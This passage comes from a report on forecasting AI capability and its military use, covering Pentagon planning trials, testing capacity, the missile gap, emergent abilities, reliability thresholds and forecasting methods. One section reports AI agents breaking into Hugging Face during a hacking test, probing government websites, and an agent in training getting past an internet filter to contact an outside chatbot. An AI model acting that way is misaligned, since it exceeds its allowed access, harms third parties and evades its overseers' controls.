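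| | Time to produce plans | Viable and tactically valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 19 minutes | 48% |
| Machines | under 1 minute | 97% for the best |

The quality comparison is unfair to the people because it sets the best machine results against typical human ones. Suppose all seven teams' tools were equally good, with 80% of their plans viable, and judges scored 20 plans from each. The best of the seven would score about 91% on average through luck alone. Henley doesn't report how many plans the judges scored, so we can't tell how much luck contributed to the 97%, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%.

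DASH 3 also didn't properly test the weakness the general had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added its effects manually, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Ohlund said his team saw no invented or irrelevant answers from the AI, but one participant described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that people then had to build on.

The experiments are good evidence that AI can produce usable plans quickly in a simulation. They don't form a trend, because each one tests a different decision out of the 52 into which the Air Force divides command and control. Plans that were 97% viable in September can't be compared with weapon choices that were 70% valid in July. To measure progress, the Air Force would need to:

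- repeat the same decision every year, with new scenarios of similar difficulty
- fix the scoring rules in advance and publish the number of plans scored
- publish results for every tool as well as the best one
- time crews with and without the tools until they commit to a plan
- rerun at least one old tool each year, to separate better software from easier scenarios
- run some trials against an opposing team that can change its tactics, and report those separately.

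The old tool would link old and new tests, as some models link old and new benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. The Air Force expected to hold four DASH events in 2026, but *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, June 2026) still relied on the 2025 results.

### Who would do the testing

Repeated testing needs staff, and the Pentagon has few people for some of this work. In October 2026 GAO published an audit of how the department carries out its responsible AI policy, which includes checking systems before use and monitoring them afterwards. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024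 until August 2025.

GAO also asked officials about ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six of the projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. GAO selected these ten from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. Identifying a risk can also be a sign of careful testing.

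The division mainly supports and coordinates other offices, so its vacancies don't show how much testing the Pentagon as a whole can do. A separate office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, independently oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. In his memo, he justified the cut by saying a review had found redundant and non-essential work there.

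The Pentagon maintains that it can test faster without giving up oversight. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted the October audit's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. But its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The Pentagon also plans to modernise weapons testing with more digital tools. In a separate review, covered by MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, GAO made 13 recommendations on testing policy. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

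Kane and Chaudhry report that the number of AI suppliers cleared for the most classified networks rose from one to eight in May 2026, without a matching increase in evaluation capacity. A board created in January can also waive testing requirements that are not set by law. Waivers may prevent pointless delay, but they can also leave forecasters without the results they need. AISI took five months to build its hardest cyber test, about three times as long as a typical leading model has recently stayed in first place.

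### The missile gap

Estimating a rival's forces means working with even less data. The United States did this badly between 1957 and 1961, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than it actually was. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The joint estimates that US intelligence agencies made afterwards have since been declassified.

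| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity to have 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961: 200 (Air Force), 150 (CIA) or 50 (Army and Navy) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Later evidence put the number in 1961 at about four.

American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when the flights ended in May 1960, after the Soviets shot down a plane. The photographs showed almost no missile sites, but there could have been missiles in the areas that hadn't been photographed. Analysts filled the gap by estimating what Soviet factories could produce, and the agencies treated that as a guide to what the Soviet Union would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting about production. But the first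 Soviet ICBM was huge and slow to prepare for launch, and the government chose to wait for a better one.

The disagreement in 1960 also followed institutional interests. The Air Force, which ran the bombers and land-based ICBMs that a missile gap would justify, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. That doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, and it can't explain the whole error. The highest estimate was four times the lowest, but even the lowest was about twelve times the real number, because missing data led all the agencies to overestimate.

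Satellite photographs corrected it. They began arriving in August 1960 and soon covered the areas that the planes had missed. AI has no equivalent, because a satellite can photograph a launch pad or an aircraft but can't show whether a drone's software can recognise a tank.

### What can outsiders observe?

Analysts therefore have to estimate a rival's military AI capability from proxies, which are observable things that should be related to it.

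| Proxy | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Priorities and the rough scale of effort | Whether projects work, or what secret programmes cost |
| Procurement notices | What units want, sometimes with numbers and prices | Whether the equipment arrived or units use it |
| Patents | What researchers are working on | Whether anyone built the invention, or how good it is |
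| Chips | Limits on how much AI a country can train and run | How much of that computing serves the armed forces |
| Exercises | Which equipment units have and how they plan to use it | How it performs against an enemy who isn't following a script |
| Battlefield wreckage | What hardware a force has used in combat | How many remain, or how well erased or encrypted software worked |

These could mislead a foreign analyst who applied them to the United States. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, report that the Pentagon's budget request for 2021 included $1.7 billion for autonomy and $800 million for AI. The two categories overlap in practice, because much of the military's AI research was for uncrewed vehicles. Konaev and colleagues expected many of the projects to fail, and others to reach units that would rarely use them. The analyst could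 learn from the budget where American interest lay, but not what capability the money would buy.

An analyst relying on procurement data would have overestimated Replicator, which delivered far less than the Pentagon had announced, and underestimated LUCAS, a small contract that soon put a drone into combat. A patent count could easily have missed LUCAS too, because the drone was a copy.

Chip counts are most useful for assessing large AI systems, which need expensive data centres. They are less useful for assessing small drones, whose software can run on cheap processors also used in civilian products. Even for large systems, a chip count gives only an upper limit on military use, and treating that limit as a forecast would repeat the mistake of 1958.

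Some evidence is weak because a rival would produce it whether or not it had the capability. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has a working drone swarm. The rival would show off a swarm in an exercise 90% of the time if it had one, and would stage something similar 60% of the time if it didn't. Seeing the exercise should then raise the analyst's probability only to 60%. Wreckage that contains swarm software is much harder to fake. If analysts would find it half the time when the swarm exists and 1% of the time when it doesn't, finding it raises the probability from 50% to 98%. Failing to find it lowers the probability only to about 34%, so a failed search is weak evidence that the rival has no swarm.

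Wreckage becomes available only after the rival, or someone using its weapons, has gone to war. It is also a biased sample, because drones that jammers brought down are more likely to survive intact than drones that hit their targets.

### Comparing models that anyone can download

General AI capability is easier to compare across countries, largely because several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Testers abroad can give these models the same tasks they give American ones. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

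AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16 steps.

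These data give only a lower bound on China's capabilities. A Chinese company may have a stronger unreleased model, and the army may have trained a downloaded model further on secret data. The AI Security Institute also thinks its tests slightly understate the open models' abilities, and it warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than cyber. The comparison depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. It works less well for estimating American capabilities from abroad, because the strongest American models are closed and foreign testers can use them only on the developers' terms.

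Military capability remains much harder to compare than general AI capability. Open-weight models can make the general comparison less relevant, because both sides can use them. If two armies downloaded the same model, its test scores would not show which army had more drones, better-practised crews or better data.

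## Can sudden shifts in AI use be foreseen?

Two armies with the same model may start using it years apart, and either may start suddenly. Pentagon staff took up AI in huge numbers once they had a website with commercial chatbots, and this didn't require better models. Use can also jump because a model suddenly gains an ability, or because a steadily improving ability becomes reliable enough to depend on.

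### Abilities that seem to appear at once

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As training compute increases, test scores for such an ability stay near chance over several orders of magnitude and then climb steeply. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

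If abilities really appear this way, tests of today's models can't show what the next ones will do. Failures are especially easy to misread. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its basic design was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the compute.

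In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that scoring rules create most of these jumps. Suppose that an answer has *L* digits, that the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and that the test gives credit only for a completely correct answer. If errors in different digits are independent, the model's score is about *p*ᴸ. For five-digit answers, that gives:

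| Chance of getting each digit right | Completely correct answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The model improves steadily at single digits, but its score for complete answers stays low for a long time and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method caused the apparent jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models and two kinds of arithmetic problem. When they rescored the same answers so that one wrong digit counted as better than four, the jumps disappeared. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models gave completely correct answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives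 partial credit.

A lack of medium-sized models can also make progress look abrupt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The last two models differ 13-fold in size, with none in between, so the score may have risen gradually over that range.

This hasn't settled the argument. Wei and colleagues had already considered the lack of partial credit and pointed out that jumps also occur in classification tests, where there is no long answer to get partly wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that marking a chosen option right or wrong is also an all-or-nothing measure. When they scored LaMDA by the probability it gave each option, its jumps on such tests disappeared too. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists still think this doesn't fully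 dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness contested.

The jump is real either way for someone who needs the complete answer, since a decryption key with one wrong digit, for example, is useless. But partial scores can give early warning. In the AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average but never finished, and Claude Mythos Preview soon completed the whole attack.

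Predicting when the jump will come is harder. Wei and colleagues examined six emergent tasks and found that the models' loss was already improving while their scores were still close to chance. This showed progress, but didn't let them predict how large a model would have to be before its scores rose. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds such abilities hard to foresee by extrapolating from smaller models. If testers can divide a task into steps, they can work out how reliable each step must become, and sometimes give a rough date for the jump. If nobody has thought of testing for an ability, a forecaster can only list candidates, such as the tasks that current models still fail.

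### How often technologies jump

Abrupt progress is easier to count in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity was growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention now takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

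AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years, calls those of at least a hundred years "large", and calls a jump "robust" if it clearly breaks with a well-established trend. That last step is a matter of judgement. It examined 38 trends:

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

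Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, because some affected more than one trend. The ten include the first atomic bombs, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

AI Impacts found jumps in 12 of 38 trends (32%), but it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them and treats its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that a third of those would also pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

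Many of the trends run for centuries, so neither percentage is the chance of a jump in the next ten years. The same history supports two estimates of that chance, which differ by a factor of 13. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per thousand years of trend, which suggests a 1% chance per decade. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, which suggests a 13% chance for a technology that sets ten new records in a decade.

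Both measures may be wrong for AI. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A model only one year ahead of the trend would have eight times the expected horizon. That could upset a defence plan, but AI Impacts would not count it because the jump is shorter than ten years. Chess programs, for example, made no jump that large between 1984 and 2018.

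The causes of past jumps are more useful to a forecaster than their frequency. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains why the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes in 1957. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds, but rockets couldn't set a record for crossing an ocean until they had the range. A ballistic missile must fly very fast to travel that far, so the first one with that range was certain to beat every aircraft easily. Anyone who had plotted both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump.

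The atomic bomb was much harder to predict from trends. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, and physicists had discovered nuclear fission only a few years earlier.

A jump in one measure can also have little military effect. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, whereas the previous record that Grace knows of was about one mile. The gun could bombard Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells carried little explosive and it could not be aimed at anything smaller than a city. The Soviet missile of 1957 was a far more important weapon, yet the Soviet Union deployed very few.

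### A steady trend and a fixed requirement

Sudden adoption doesn't require a jump in capability. Suppose that an armed force will hand over a one-hour mission only to a system that succeeds at least 95% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests a simple way to estimate when a system will be good enough. He assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. If its 50% time horizon is *H* hours, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

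success = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

For a one-hour mission, the success rate rises from 50% at a 1-hour horizon to 84% at 4 hours, 96% at 16 hours and 99% at 64 hours. The system meets the 95% requirement at a horizon of 13.5 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 8 to 16 hours in that time, and the success rate rises only from 92% to 96%. During those four months, the armed force goes from never using the system to using it for every such mission.

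The date depends heavily on how reliable the system must be. Starting from a one-hour horizon, with the same doubling time, the system would reach 90% reliability after 11 months, 95% after 15 months and 99% after two years. Each further "nine" multiplies the necessary horizon by about ten and adds roughly 13 months.

These dates are probably too early, because the assumption of a constant failure rate fits the measurements poorly. With a constant rate, a model's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough. Claude Mythos Preview fits less well. METR put its 80% horizon at 3.1 hours and its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, a ratio of at most 19%.

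In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. New analysis had convinced him that agents fail more often early in a task than later. This changes the formula to

success = 0.5^((*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *k* is about 0.6 for most models. The table compares both versions with METR's own curve, using the slope of roughly 0.6 that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6.

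| 50% horizon | Success on a one-hour mission, constant failure rate | Ord's revised version | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| 64 hours | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| Horizon needed for 95% | 13.5 hours | 77 hours | 135 hours |

If time horizons double every four months, Ord's revised version implies a ten-month delay in adoption, and METR's curve implies a 13-month delay. The uncertainty grows as the required reliability rises. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well can give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

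The average success rate also doesn't show why a model fails. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant or rising failure rate, could produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate these explanations. Zhao finds no evidence in METR's data that the failure rate falls within tasks. There are signs that it rises for some leading models, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm.

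Whether a user can rely on a model depends partly on whether its failures are random or confined to particular missions. Suppose a model succeeds on 84% of one-hour missions. If every mission carries the same 16% risk of failure, a user who can recognise a failure and try again will succeed within two attempts 97% of the time. Trying again is possible with software but rarely with a missile. If the model always succeeds at 84% of missions and always fails at the rest, a second attempt is useless, but a user who learns which missions it can do may hand those over immediately.

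METR's data are closer to the second case than they would be if failures were independent. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. A force may therefore adopt AI for one kind of mission after another instead of all at once.

Use will also spread gradually if each unit sets its own requirement. It is most likely to jump when one certification standard applies to a whole force. A forecaster who knows the standard can give the time horizon it requires and a range of dates, probably at least a year wide, for when AI systems will reach it. Forecasting those dates also depends on tests with realistic missions, because METR measures time horizons on software tasks with no opponent.

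### Rules, disputes and pauses

In 2025, nobody could have predicted from capability trends that the Pentagon would soon demand the latest models within 30 days of public release. After it announced the rule in January 2026, part of the forecast became easy, because each new release came with a target date for military use. A leading model deployed on day 30 would typically have less than three weeks left in first place, since the median leading model holds that position for about seven weeks.

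Kane and Chaudhry agree with the Pentagon that many of its barriers to AI should have been removed long ago, but they think the deadline could defeat its own purpose. The January strategy left the method for meeting it to later guidance. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month target and also called for reliable, controllable systems, but it named no office to ensure this and provided no money. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models give false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. If operators discover such failures, they may stop trusting a model and work around it. The deadline could therefore cause a sudden fall in use as well as a sudden rise.

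Suppliers' decisions can also change how AI is used. Anthropic's attempt to enforce limits on the use of Claude led to a dispute with the Pentagon. After the dispute, on 1 May 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Forecasters could not have predicted this from Claude's test scores.

Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after a similar dispute. Two well-known cases in the nine years after Maven began suggest a chance of very roughly 20% a year, though two cases are a weak basis for an estimate. Having eight suppliers makes the Pentagon much less likely to lose access to all of them, but more likely to have a serious dispute with at least one. If each supplier had a 5% chance of such a dispute in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 34%. A new law or a security flaw common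 to many models could still affect all eight at once.

Developers can also pause their own work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

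A broader pause followed in September, and accounts of its cause differ. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI reported that the trigger was an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause with incidents during the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. The timing was close to unpredictable if a single failure caused the pause, but if incidents had been building up for months, a forecaster who followed them could at least have given a pause a higher probability.

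OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so it gave no end date. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, but by December the AI Security Institute was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The effect of a pause depends mainly on its length. If a developer's time horizon normally doubles every four months, two weeks without progress leave it about 8% below the trend, and six months leave it about 65% below. The world's leading model would fall that far below the trend only if every leading developer stopped.

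Forecasters can put dates on decisions that have a deadline. They can also list possible shocks, such as a serious accident, a broken contract, a court ruling or the start of a war, and estimate how much each would change AI use. But they can rarely say which of these shocks will happen in a given year.

### A century of weapons science in ten years

AI could also change warfare suddenly by speeding up research into other weapons and sensors. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a scenario about submarines and say that they avoid predicting dates.

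In the scenario, AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, so by 2040 the field reaches a level that would otherwise have come in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Before the last one goes on its first patrol, sensing science would be fifty years ahead of what its designers could have expected by the end of its service life, which implies that its service life ends around 2080.

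The result depends on the assumption that AI makes research ten times as fast. Research would have to go at least five times as fast for science in 2040 to reach the level otherwise expected in 2080. Suppose that AI speeds up most of the work tenfold, but a fifth of it, such as building sensors and testing them at sea, can't go any faster. Research overall then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, and science in 2040 reaches only the level otherwise expected in 2066. A navy would still have to turn the science into working sensors and field them, and the submarines' owner could develop countermeasures.

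Experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues contrast Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science down by making wrong theories more useful for prediction, so that researchers keep them for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will speed up science is getting stronger, but they find very few measurements of the effect and no sound way to project them.

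Superconductors show how a real breakthrough might happen. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Detectors made from them are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, and would be easier to use at sea if the materials worked at higher temperatures. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for such materials but has not yet produced a breakthrough. The field has made sudden progress without AI before. In 1987 a new compound raised the record temperature to over 90 kelvin, although physicists had until recently believed that the limit was about 30. AI Impacts counts this as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

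Fear of a sudden shift could be dangerous even if none comes. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country that is behind has little reason to attack if its rival's advantage grows slowly, but more reason to strike first if it expects the rival to gain a sudden and decisive advantage.

Defence planners prepare for a possible war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts in the same way. This approach suits the submarine scenario. To turn that scenario into a forecast, researchers would need to measure how much AI speeds up a whole field of experimental science, including laboratory work and sea trials.

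## What would better forecasting methods need?

Researchers have listed many gaps in AI forecasting and military forecasting, but they disagree about which to fill first. Measuring how much AI speeds up experimental science would fill one of them.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 proposed research questions and methods, and 12 of those 15 then rated the proposals from 1 to 5. They rated validating forecasts as the most important question, at 4.62. The table shows some of their ratings for methods.

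| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Combining statistics with human judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Choosing clear and effective forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Observers inside AI laboratories | 3.84 | 3.03 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |
| Calibration training | 2.79 | 3.98 |

Sarma and colleagues also want more validation and a mix of statistical models and human analysts, but they make tournaments one of their main priorities. This conflicts with the Delphi study less than it seems to, because only eight experts rated tournaments in that study, and their ratings varied so much that the average could easily be off by 0.8.

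The agendas differ more over what to forecast. The Delphi experts rated the question of whether to focus on AI's capabilities or its impact only 3.42 for importance. Sarma and colleagues treat the lack of tested models linking the two as a major gap, but they mean mainly economic impact. Connable, writing for NATO, focuses on war and argues that the alliance needs evidence from land wars around the world before it can choose weapons well, even for use against Russia. He also thinks better data and methods are readily available, whereas Sarma and colleagues think AI companies hold much of the most useful evidence about AI progress.

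### Questions that close within two years

Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away as a substitute for scoring forecasts of AGI. Organisers would use standard question formats, record how well each type of forecaster does, and give the more accurate types more weight on longer-range questions.

The US intelligence agencies' tournament showed that scoring can identify good forecasters of world affairs. There is less evidence that it can do so for AI. In the second year of Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark contest, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. A government that relied on superforecasters' general reputation would have chosen the wrong group for this subject.

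It takes many questions to identify a skilled forecaster. Suppose one forecaster says 70% for events that happen 70% of the time, and another always says 50%. The first has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.25. That gap would reach twice its standard error after about 84 independent questions. A contest with four benchmark questions a year would need 21 years, and longer in practice, because one strong model can settle several questions at once. A useful tournament therefore needs dozens of questions a year on subjects that don't all depend on the same models, such as chip production, military contracts and robot trials.

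Sarma and colleagues consider it an open problem how to use forecasters' short-term records to weight their long-term forecasts. Organisers could start by asking the same people for forecasts six, 12 and 24 months ahead and checking whether the most accurate forecasters at six months are still the most accurate at 24.

### Backtests and the growth of error

Old data can provide thousands of tests of a forecasting method at once, without the wait for new questions to close. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) began with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. They kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each past year, they then forecast later costs using only the data available by that year.

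Their model is a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + shock

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random departure from it. Shocks accumulate, so if a new factory makes a product unexpectedly cheap, the next random-walk forecast starts from the lower price, while a forecast from an ordinary trend line has the price returning to the line.

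To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add *τ* times the average of the last *m* yearly changes to today's value. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same data, the average of (error/*K*)² should be

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which more data cannot remove. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift. It grows faster because a slightly wrong drift moves the forecast further off every year, but it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about *K*.

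With *m* = 5, a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 1.5*K* one year ahead and 7.7*K* ten years ahead. With *m* = 16, the ten-year figure falls to 4.3*K*. Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, all made with *m* = 5. Errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gave, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the formula matched the errors closely. The errors also fell roughly as expected when they used more data, up to 16 yearly changes.

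Farmer and Lafond weakened the test by selecting the 53 technologies using the whole record, including years that the method then had to forecast. A real forecaster could not have known in advance to leave out nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The method also estimates the likely size of the error for technologies that keep improving, but it does not predict which technologies will.

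### What this means for short AI series

Records of AI progress are much shorter. The formula gives a finite answer only if *m* is greater than 3, which requires at least five yearly readings, so a yearly series that starts in 2024 is too short to use. Monthly readings avoid this problem but help less than one might expect. The table gives typical errors as multiples of *K*, the yearly shock, assuming independent shocks.

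| Data | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, monthly | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 7 years, yearly | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 7 years, monthly | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 20 years, yearly | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last readings. Testing more models between 2019 and 2026 gives a better estimate of *K*, but the estimate of the growth rate will hardly improve until the data cover a longer period.

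To convert these errors into hours of METR's time horizon, a forecaster needs a value for *K*. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had bigger shocks, and their fitted line implies a *K* of about 1 for something that doubles every 196 days, METR's rate since 2019. With seven yearly changes, a typical error two years ahead is a factor of seven. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, so the central forecast for February 2028 is about 160 hours. One typical error in each direction gives a range of 22 to 1,100 hours.

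This is a rough guess, because no technology in the data improved as fast as METR's horizon, and the data measure costs rather than abilities. If *K* were 0.3, the range would be about 90 to 290 hours. METR's line fits its data very well, with an R² of 0.98 according to Ge and colleagues, but a random walk with a strong drift can also produce a high R². The faster growth since 2024 suggests the shocks are large.

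Farmer and Lafond divided each technology's forecast errors by its own *K*, which let them analyse computers and beer together. AI researchers could pool dozens of short AI series on coding, mathematics, cyber operations and driving in the same way. These series would provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the same few models set the records in most of them.

Backtests are also possible for weapons. In *Anticipating the Next Technology*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021) fitted their formula to their 800-year record of infantry weapons, using only what a forecaster in 1800 could have known, and measured its errors up to 1900. They did the same for two other centuries. The test isn't clean, because they used the results to help choose among five curves, one of which had a bend in 1832 that nobody could have known about in 1800.

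### Outside review

The AI Futures Project moved a forecast by almost five years in December 2025, largely because it corrected its own model. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to find such errors earlier. Their proposals include rebuilding Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* and similar models, varying each assumption to see which ones most affect the predicted date, and paying critics to construct scenarios in which the forecasts fail. They also want a public record of the assumptions in every leading model, so that if two models disagree by ten years, readers could check whether the difference comes from assumptions about compute growth or about the difficulty of research.

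They say similar reviews have proved valuable in intelligence analysis, but give no figures for how much accuracy improved. In the debate over METR's AI trend, for example, Ge and colleagues could fit a rival curve because METR had published its data, and they published their own code in turn. Results from later models soon ruled out their simplest curve, but open data let both sides make predictions that others could check.

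Reviewers also need to be independent of the organisations they assess. A company that raises money by promising rapid progress has an incentive to endorse forecasts of rapid progress, and a regulator whose budget depends on the danger has an incentive to overstate it.

### Tests that stay hidden and keep changing

To deal with saturation and contamination, Sarma and colleagues propose permanent funding for organisations that write new tests, keep some secret and generate others automatically. They prefer several tests that lose their usefulness at different rates to a single definitive one.

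One of the review's promising examples is LiveCodeBench, which uses recent programming problems so that models are less likely to have seen the answers. Another is FrontierMath, which was designed to last far longer than ordinary benchmarks, but its hardest tier was saturated five months after the review appeared. Keeping questions secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but better models can still solve them.

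When tests are renewed frequently, a score of 60% on this year's test may not mean the same as 60% on last year's. Testers can link the two tests by running old models on the new tasks. Open-weight models are good for this because testers can keep a copy, while a company can withdraw a closed model.

### Separate forecasts for capability, fielding and effect

Forecasters need separate questions about whether a capability will exist, whether it will be fielded and what effect it will have. Their answers to each also need separate scores, because someone who is good at predicting benchmark results may not be good at predicting procurement.

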